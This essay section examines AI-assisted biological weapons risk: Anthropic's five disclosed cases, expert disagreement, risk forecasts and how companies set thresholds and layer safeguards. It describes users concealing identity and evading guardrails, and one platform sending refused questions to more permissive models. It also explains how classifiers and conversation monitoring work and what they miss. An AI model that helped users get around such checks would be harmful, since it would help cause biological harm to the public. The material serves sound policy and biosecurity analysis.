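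Some of the report's inferences are a stretch, including one in the bird flu case. Anthropic called the project "a research plan in its very early phases" but treated it as evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop the skills and materials to create more dangerous pathogens. It made this connection mainly because labels in the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus, which most groups that study bird flu experimentally would have.

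Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* greatly overstated the finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. The five published cases cannot be used to estimate how common such work is, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones.

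Outsiders can't check much of this because they have no transcripts, and without the names they can't look up the scientists' publications or find out what their institutes do. Even Anthropic saw only part of the activity, since the platform in the chikungunya case used a service that doesn't retain conversations. Two former US officials reviewed the report before its release, according to Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but Volz doesn't say whether they saw any of the conversations.

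Anthropic said that naming the scientists could expose them to harm, which is a good reason for secrecy. The secrecy also means that readers have to trust the company's description of each project.

### Basic research or a warning?

The two reviewers were more certain than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, spoke of "bad actors" trying to improve their chances of building pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that it was concerning for a military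 institution to do such work.

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, thought Anthropic had little to be alarmed about. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, he told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic biology. Researchers often take mutations that already occur in nature and test their effects in a suitable laboratory virus or a stand-in for one. This can help them understand how a virus spreads and how to treat it.

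His description fits the orthopoxvirus project well, but it fits the chikungunya proposal less well if Anthropic described that proposal accurately, because the plan was to produce more harmful forms of the virus. Basic research can also be dangerous, so calling a project basic doesn't settle whether an AI company should help with it.

Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes essays on risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes Andersen as also fearing that companies like Anthropic can judge a type of research dangerous and "just shut it down". Anthropic could not shut down the research in these cases; it withdrew its own help, and the chikungunya project carried on. The worry would be more serious if a few companies controlled tools that biologists could not work without and all refused the same research.

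Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told *Science* that it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country had an active programme. Anthropic may have some of this information but published very little of it.

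Wain-Hobson replies that nobody *Science* interviewed mentioned that the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identity and get around the guardrails. He doesn't think conscientious scientists doing basic research behave like that. He is right that any account of the cases should include the concealment, which makes the users harder to trust. But any scientist in a blocked country would need much of the same concealment, and it can't settle Koblentz's question about weapons.

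Wain-Hobson went further in an earlier essay, *Anthropic Park*, arguing that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today would be to threaten or cause harm. He opposes this kind of research in general, including work by well-known Western virologists, so his conclusion depends more on that wider view than on anything Anthropic found about these particular scientists.

Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, as saying that he had seen no example from Anthropic that people could not have achieved without AI. Anthropic also found limited uplift in the bird flu case. Eloit added that AI puts such methods within reach of more people and might discover new ways to make a pathogen more harmful. The cases don't provide evidence that AI widens access, since all five involved people who already had access to expertise.

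Wain-Hobson also says that Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, thought none of this was evidence of an imminent attack but that experts had reason to be "very, very worried". Those words may not be Esvelt's, because Céline Gounder (2026) used "I am very, very worried" as a heading in *Anthropic report* on the day Anthropic's report came out. Whoever wrote the passage was worried about AI speeding up advanced biology in a country that imports the raw materials for its medicines and is losing trust in vaccines and public health bodies. Most of these concerns would be just as serious in a natural pandemic.

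### Experts, when the warning was about novices

When Amodei wrote about biological weapons in January, his main worry was a loner without the skill to make them. The people in these cases already had scientific training, and several had laboratories and government money. If AI helped them, it did so by saving time or improving their plans, which is uplift to experts. Claude Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. A capable research group could have written it without Claude, but would presumably have taken longer.

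The absence of novices doesn't show that the original warning was wrong. Anthropic's classifiers target the questions a novice would be most likely to ask, and its 30-day search covered only activity it associated with state institutions. Anthropic also regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and it chose to report the subtler cases. Wain-Hobson cites a BBC article in which Google described a cruder request, from someone who tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from Gemini. It isn't clear who that person was or whether they could have followed such a guide.

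Security specialists still seem to worry most that AI will make biological weapons easier for less-skilled people and states to develop. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 people who work on national security, who thought this was AI's chief threat. The five cases neither support nor contradict this view.

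The cases do show that safeguards have to handle more than novices asking how to make known weapons. A classifier can recognise those requests, but it may have nothing to detect when a toxicologist asks for help designing a painkiller. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, which would mean checking who the user is as well as what they ask. Weber told Volz that he wanted the same restriction.

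### How people used the report in the debate over slowing AI

The report came out during an argument about whether AI was advancing too fast. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier, warning that AI might kill everyone, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* two days after the report. Fox Business ran a segment about Coxon with its story on the cases, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Bettelheim and Owens wrote that the week's warnings about human extinction were drawing attention to how scientists already used AI in dangerous experiments.

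Coxon was warning about the danger from superhuman systems, whereas most of the help described in the five cases was with writing, planning and data analysis. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, took a similar view of current chatbots in a second New York Times article. According to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos, he thought their net effect on biological risk was relatively limited, but that models built specifically for biology could change this.

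Amodei's essay also proposed banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, and the five cases support that ban better than they support slowing AI development. All five involved models that Anthropic had already released, and it retired one, Claude Sonnet 4, while the bird flu researcher was still using it. Slower development would not take away anyone's access to released models, but it would delay stronger ones, which Anthropic expects to have more effect on both medicine and misuse. It would also give companies more time to learn how to verify their users.

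Others used the report to argue for regulation. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no law requiring it to. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. The chikungunya case supports their argument, because when Claude refused questions, the platform sent them to more permissive models.

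In October, Jason Kaelber wrote in War on the Rocks that the disclosure had "added fuel" to the debate over slowing AI. He argued that slowing the leading models or strengthening their safeguards might hold back cyberattacks but probably not biological threats, because the most important tools for designing viruses and proteins are not chatbots. In the venom case, though, the researcher used Claude to build a system for designing toxins.

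## How do biosecurity experts judge the emphasis?

Experts disagree about the warning as a whole as well as about Anthropic's five cases. In *Anonymous answers*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours published the unsigned views of twelve biosecurity experts on AI and found no consensus among them. One thought that chatbots were not a threat but that other AI tools might be.

### Many attempts at a low chance

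MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt is among the most worried. He works on evolutionary engineering and on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), a set of slides for California legislators, he listed his gene-drive papers under the heading "Personal history/bias".

In September 2026 he asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". He accepts that any single design for a pandemic weapon might fail, as most ideas in biology do. But he worries about the number of "shots on goal", according to the post that Noahpinion quotes. If n independent attempts each have a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success, and a thousand have about a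 63% chance.

The formula is right, but each attempt takes materials and laboratory time, and the attempts might not be independent. If a single AI model produces all the designs, they may share a mistake. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the model has misunderstood something essential about how viruses spread between people. The chance of a success from a thousand designs then falls from 63% to about 6%, and more designs could not raise it above 10%. Even 6% would be alarming, so this objection weakens Esvelt's argument but does not refute it.

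Success rates for simpler designs have risen fast. Jason Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering and how natural viruses jump between species, writes in War on the Rocks that with the best methods of 2022, about one in a thousand designed proteins attached to its target. By 2025 about half did, so a small team could make progress at low cost. But while a laboratory can easily check whether a protein attaches to its target, it can't easily check whether a new virus would spread through a human population, so an attacker would have much less feedback.

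Esvelt also says that a chatbot combined facts from fields he didn't know well to describe a kind of biological weapon he hadn't known was possible. He has good reason not to say what it was, so nobody can check how new or practical it is. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government, to test a chatbot before its release, and that he "went cold" as it told him how to plan a massacre. Both men could recognise a dangerous idea, so their reports are better evidence of how AI might help an expert than of how it might help a novice.

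In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi is less concerned with how large the risk is than with how governments will know when to act. He recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the signal for an emergency. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. He wants similar triggers for AI, agreed on before a crisis.

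| What Panjabi is watching for | The measure he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA sellers, remote-controlled laboratories and benchtop synthesisers |

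The idea is sensible, but Panjabi's triggers are harder to use than the one for bird flu. Hospital data can show within days whether a virus is spreading, whereas measuring how much experience AI replaces could take a year-long trial, and people would still argue about what counts as "substantially". Some of the measures also serve to detect the trigger, so they would have to be in place beforehand. In 2023 the bird flu trigger would have committed billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments, and Panjabi's list needs an equally definite response for when a tester finds something. He thinks AI has not yet removed the need for DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

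### Why others are not alarmed

David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, doesn't regard AI as a fundamentally new threat. Scientists have debated for decades whether to publish risky biology research. According to the Spanish-language news site El Destape, he thinks the internet and automatic translation had already made sensitive protocols easier to find, and AI merely speeds up the search. A chatbot can't supply the materials, equipment and technical skill needed to assemble a working virus. Drew Endy, the Stanford synthetic biologist, takes a similar view of today's chatbots, though not of future models built for biology.

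Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has tried putting an AI model in charge of a laboratory. El Destape reports that GPT-5 could not take control because the human staff refused to give it the substances it asked for. This is reassuring about an AI system acting alone in a well-run laboratory, but it is little evidence about what a malicious person with a laboratory could do with the AI's help. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also points out that an AI system could pay someone to do the physical work.

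Other doubters think few attackers would want a biological weapon even if they could make one. François Belloux, a biologist, says that such weapons are hard to direct and awkward to handle, and that there are much better ways to kill people. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI heard much the same from professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that an attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, and that a government that vaccinated its own people first would give itself away. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

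Olvera adds that AI also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier to plan. If every method becomes easier, an attacker who preferred a bomb before may still prefer one. Studies of uplift usually miss this because they compare people who have AI with people who don't, not biology with the other weapons an attacker might choose.

This reasoning applies less to the rare attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, for whom contagion is an advantage. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it.

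Claus Wilke has designed viruses by computer, and his job includes developing AI systems for designing proteins. He accepts that somebody may one day do harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing up to a couple of thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. In the extracts Belshaw published in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke's main reason is that a virus generally can't be both very deadly and very contagious. Ordinary seasonal flu infects the upper airways and spreads easily, while H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but limits its spread. Wilke thinks that nobody has done the basic science needed to combine severity with easy spread, and that believing AI could work it out without experiments is closer to religion than science.

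Wilke also argues that the virus that is deadliest for each person infected would not kill the most people. A hypothetical virus that kills half of the 10,000 people it infects would cause 5,000 deaths, while one that infects four billion people and kills one in 200 would cause 20 million. He considers COVID-19 close to the worst possible combination, because it was severe enough to kill many millions and mild enough for people to ignore.

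The trade-off is only a tendency, however. Smallpox, for example, killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it and still spread for centuries. And if COVID-19 marks the limit, a pathogen could still kill many millions of people. That limit would rule out the end of civilisation, which is what Wilke mainly set out to dispute, but not the attack Amodei described in January 2026, with casualties potentially in the millions. On such an attack, Wilke and Amodei disagree about how soon anyone could carry it out.

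### How hard is the laboratory work?

Bellamy's argument about skill is part of an older dispute over tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of George Mason University's biodefence programme, has written extensively about why states and terrorists struggled to acquire biological weapons. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces her as one of the main voices stressing tacit knowledge and organisational problems.

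Doubters argue that people learn laboratory skills by working beside someone who already has them, "not from reading the entire internet", as Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*. Some of the knowledge is also shared among members of a team who have worked together for years, and a list of tips won't reproduce it. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that having the right genetic material is far from having a deadly agent.

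In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey replied in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that trusting tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. From cases like his, they conclude that an AI model can put into words much of what a technical project needs. The example shows that a determined person can learn demanding practical work alone, but chemistry, unlike much biological work, doesn't involve keeping anything alive. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded, and the people who tried something similar and gave up are mostly unknown.

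SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, published a fuller reply in October 2026. In it, Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the term "tacit knowledge" now covers very different skills, some of which take days to learn and others years.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
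| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an undocumented failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree with the doubters that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they say the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, about 7,500 students enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

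These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone, since most graduates and competition entrants had teachers, colleagues and a proper laboratory. The crucial claim is that the simplest route avoids the harder skills. SecureBio can't responsibly describe that route in public, so outsiders have to trust its scientists on this point.

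Even experienced practitioners disagree widely about how many people could misuse viral genomes. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans already have the means to do so. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if industry is counted. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70, including industry. They differed mainly over how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice what was going on.

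Most of the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the doubters. But a few succeeded using only the internet, which supports SecureBio, although the researchers had provided the laboratory and materials.

SecureBio's argument, if right, also creates a difficulty for the executives. If basic skills are enough and hundreds of thousands of people have them, a lack of skill can't be what has prevented attacks, and AI would add little danger by supplying it. AI would matter mainly by telling people with some training what to do with their training. An angry biology graduate would then be a greater danger than the unskilled loner Amodei described in January.

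### A real risk, but in the wrong place

Kaelber thinks both camps do harm, because people who predict an AI-made supervirus encourage unrealistic remedies such as bombing data centres, and dismissive biologists like Wilke and Bellamy encourage complacency. He himself worries about states, companies and well-equipped laboratories using design tools. He describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry treatments into the brain. A similar approach could change what a dangerous virus does, and he expects such work to need ever smaller teams and budgets.

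Kaelber and Wilke disagree sharply about AI but want the government to fund much the same things. Kaelber mainly recommends preparing for viruses that scientists already know. Wilke recommends early detection of outbreaks, steady vaccination, research into fast vaccines and antivirals, and cleaner indoor air.

Richard Moulange, AI and biosecurity policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, would also shift attention from beginners to attackers with middling skills and resources, who he thinks are getting the most dangerous boost from AI. Amodei's essays and most of the published trials give this group little space.

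Epidemiologists tend to ask what happens after a release as well as before it. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) reprints a discussion between Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, and Claire Dillavou, an applied epidemiologist who has worked in technology and AI. They accept that AI speeds up reading, protein design and the planning of experiments, but expect physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Like Wilke, they stress the trade-off between deadliness and spread, though they consider it very hard, rather than impossible, to get around. They also point out that the same abilities could help doctors diagnose illness and scientists develop vaccines. They don't claim to know how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

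The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government in June 2025. In its account of the meeting, the Federation treats chatbots and design tools as separate risks, and advises officials not to assume that impressive answers mean real ability or that today's obstacles will last. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

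Several participants thought that the most practical protections are outside the AI models, in checks on supplies, monitoring and emergency planning. These protections have problems too. BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological attacks on cities, repeatedly raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and people stopped trusting it. The federation doesn't say how many of the 50 participants held each view, so its account shows the range of opinions better than how common each one was.

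### Putting a number on the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most serious attempt to measure expert opinion. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. Another 22 participants were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

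| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA synthesis screening | 0.4% |

Over a decade, a constant yearly chance of 0.3% would add up to about 3%, 1.5% to about 14%, and 0.4% to about 4%. The typical expert thought that AI could make such an epidemic several times as likely, and that safeguards could undo most of the increase. Those safeguards included keeping the most capable models closed, so they would offer less protection if equally capable open-weight models were available.

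Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' figures then implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Active Site's results were known. AI had already passed the virology test, yet the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic for 2028 was again 0.3%. The survey asked different people and used a slightly wider definition, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely, the later estimate should have been higher. People may say that a test result would alarm them, then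 decide after seeing it that the test meant less than they had thought.

The respondents also predicted the trial's results, and most expected too much of the chatbots. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with chatbots would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. With only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The size of the virologists' overestimate is still striking, since they know the work. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

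Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

None of these medians is strong evidence on its own. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The figures also include accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, so they are not estimates of terrorism alone. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an online critique, notes that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 study and only 46 finished it. The survey took 5 to 15 hours, and people who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to spend that long on it.

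*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to make a separate estimate, which covers only lone attackers. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as flu, and also proves useful in a study of attack planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of around two million deaths per epidemic. The estimate is for a hypothetical ability that the published trials have not found.

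*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's mid-2026 survey of AI experts, bears more directly on whether biology deserves first place. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and fewer expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon. But the threshold of 50 deaths is far below the toll of a pandemic, so the executives could accept this ranking and still fear biology more.

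### Who pays the experts

Several of the experts have a stake in the answer. An AI company paid Relman to look for dangers. According to the Hindustan Times, SecureBio's test has influenced AI companies' decisions about safeguards. The test would matter less if the danger turned out to be small. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, co-hosted and funded the federation's meeting. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that is particularly concerned about engineered pandemics, has made more than $290 million in biosecurity grants.

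Olvera thinks such incentives push public discussion towards worst cases, because many of the people who understand the work best are in laboratories or government and don't write about it. But the doubters have interests too. Wilke develops AI tools for biology, Bellamy works in AI research, and Kelly runs a biotechnology business, so strict controls could make their work harder. These interests on both sides are a reason to give more weight to results that others can check than to an expert's level of alarm, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

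### What would change their minds?

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how repeating the laboratory trial with newer models might change their estimates of the risk. If 25% of beginners with chatbots completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected lower success rates with chatbots, 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, though many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests.

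Such a result should also shift Bellamy's view, which depends on skill and materials, though he could fairly reply that the researchers had supplied the materials. For Olvera's practitioners, robots and automated laboratories that reduced the skill an attacker needs would matter more. They would also need evidence that attackers had begun to prefer biological weapons to bombs, which laboratory experiments can't provide.

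Esvelt would have less to fear if DNA sellers reliably stopped dangerous orders. He says he would love to believe they do, but calls the current defences "woefully inadequate". A repeat of the trial that again found no uplift probably wouldn't reassure him much, because he worries about what future models will discover. Kaelber's position would change if AI produced a working virus unlike any known one, because preparing for familiar viruses would no longer be enough.

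Wilke's claim is the hardest to test. A direct test of whether AI can combine deadliness with easy spread in a virus would require making such a virus, which would create the danger being studied.

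## How does the concern shape the companies' safeguards?

An AI company has to decide before each release how much help with biology its model will give the public, even if experts haven't settled how large the risk is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each check new models against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

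### The thresholds

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, and another for new ones, CB-2. OpenAI's High and Critical levels divide the subject in a similar way. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a "Critical Capability Level" for CBRN weapons, with a lower alert threshold as an early warning. (The table gives Google DeepMind's wording from the framework's 2025 edition.)

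| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | Maintains filters, vetted access, monitoring and protection against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extends those protections to more kinds of biology and advises policymakers on the likeliest threats |
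| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Withholds the model until it has sufficient safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process alone | Requires safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Give attackers with low or medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Adds safeguards, sometimes already at the alert threshold |

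CB-1 and High are almost the same threshold, and neither company gives a number for how much help is too much. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a High model might enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background, 0.01% would be 100 people.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, but it reaches Anthropic's CB-2 only if it can do the work of an expert the attackers lack. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities but, without the model, would need to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical, while Anthropic makes no such promise for CB-2.

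### Ratings by precaution

Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, according to *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025). Before May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, the second level. Claude Opus 4 was the first released under ASL-3, which limits what users can obtain from a model and protects its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift after tests that included planning trials, virology questions and attempts by experts to draw out harmful help, according to its *System card* for the model.

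In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High. The next month OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent met the definition, and it described the rating as a precaution.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has kept the High rating for later models, including GPT-5.5. It also reports that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, however, and the company took precautions with both models.

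Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. The company thought the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the model's system card. By then, Anthropic was relying less on whether a model had passed a threshold and more on its overall assessment of risk.

A rating can remain uncertain even after extensive testing. In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed pages it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, and did well on two longer virology tasks, but Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" CB-1.

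The same safeguards apply whether a model has crossed the threshold or only might have, so the difference matters little to the public. But a precautionary rating is weak evidence for the executives' warnings.

### Significant uplift, but not CB-2

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

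Both statements can be true because Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Suppose a model halves the time a competent team needs to plan its experiments, but can't supply an idea that only a leading specialist would have. The model significantly helps the team but doesn't substitute for the specialist.

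Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That is hard to accept, since a model can meet the old wording but not the new one. Mythos 5 may well be such a model. However, the old threshold also concerned new weapons, and Anthropic did not specify in its statement about uplift that the weapons would be new.

The old wording was vague and there was a fair case for revising it, though the timing looks convenient because Anthropic made the change shortly before releasing Mythos 5. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, TheZvi (2026) considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. TheZvi now expects any leading AI company to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

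Anthropic's decision not to declare the CB-2 threshold crossed changed little for its customers, because the company restricted dual-use biology research on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 anyway, much as CB-2 would have required. Had it declared the threshold crossed, it would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and give policymakers advice on detecting them. Its own recommendations to the industry would also have called for much stronger protection against theft.

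The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. Anthropic found that the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic ran an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant disease specialists from those with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model seems to have replaced scarce expertise, though the task was defensive and only five teams took part.

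MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, points out how much the decision depended on exercises run by people. Such exercises are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic has kept the split between a public and a restricted version for its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November.

### How the layers work

The companies use several layers of safeguards, so that a dangerous request that gets past one may fail at another. They begin by training the model to refuse some requests and answer others only in general terms.

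The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate AI model that checks questions and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic gives its classifiers a written "constitution" that separates permitted from restricted content. Anthropic (2026), a web page on the company's policy that includes plans from October 2024, describes classifiers that score an answer while the main model is still producing it, so they can stop the answer partway through.

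Companies can monitor conversations after the model has answered. An inexpensive model can scan large numbers of them and send suspicious ones to a more capable model or a person. Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess many of its own conversations for harm. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5, this method caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a more thorough classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

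Those figures cover all kinds of harm. Suppose they also held for biology, and that one conversation in 100,000 was dangerous. Ten million conversations would then include 100 dangerous ones, and the method would catch 94 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would also produce about 100,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be a good reason to use the method only to select conversations for investigation, as Anthropic does, and not to block them.

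All three companies also vet users who want trusted access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos. Amodei has said that drug companies already have rules for handling dangerous material and that AI companies can "piggyback on those protocols".

Vetting can keep out strangers but is less effective against trusted insiders. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed it.

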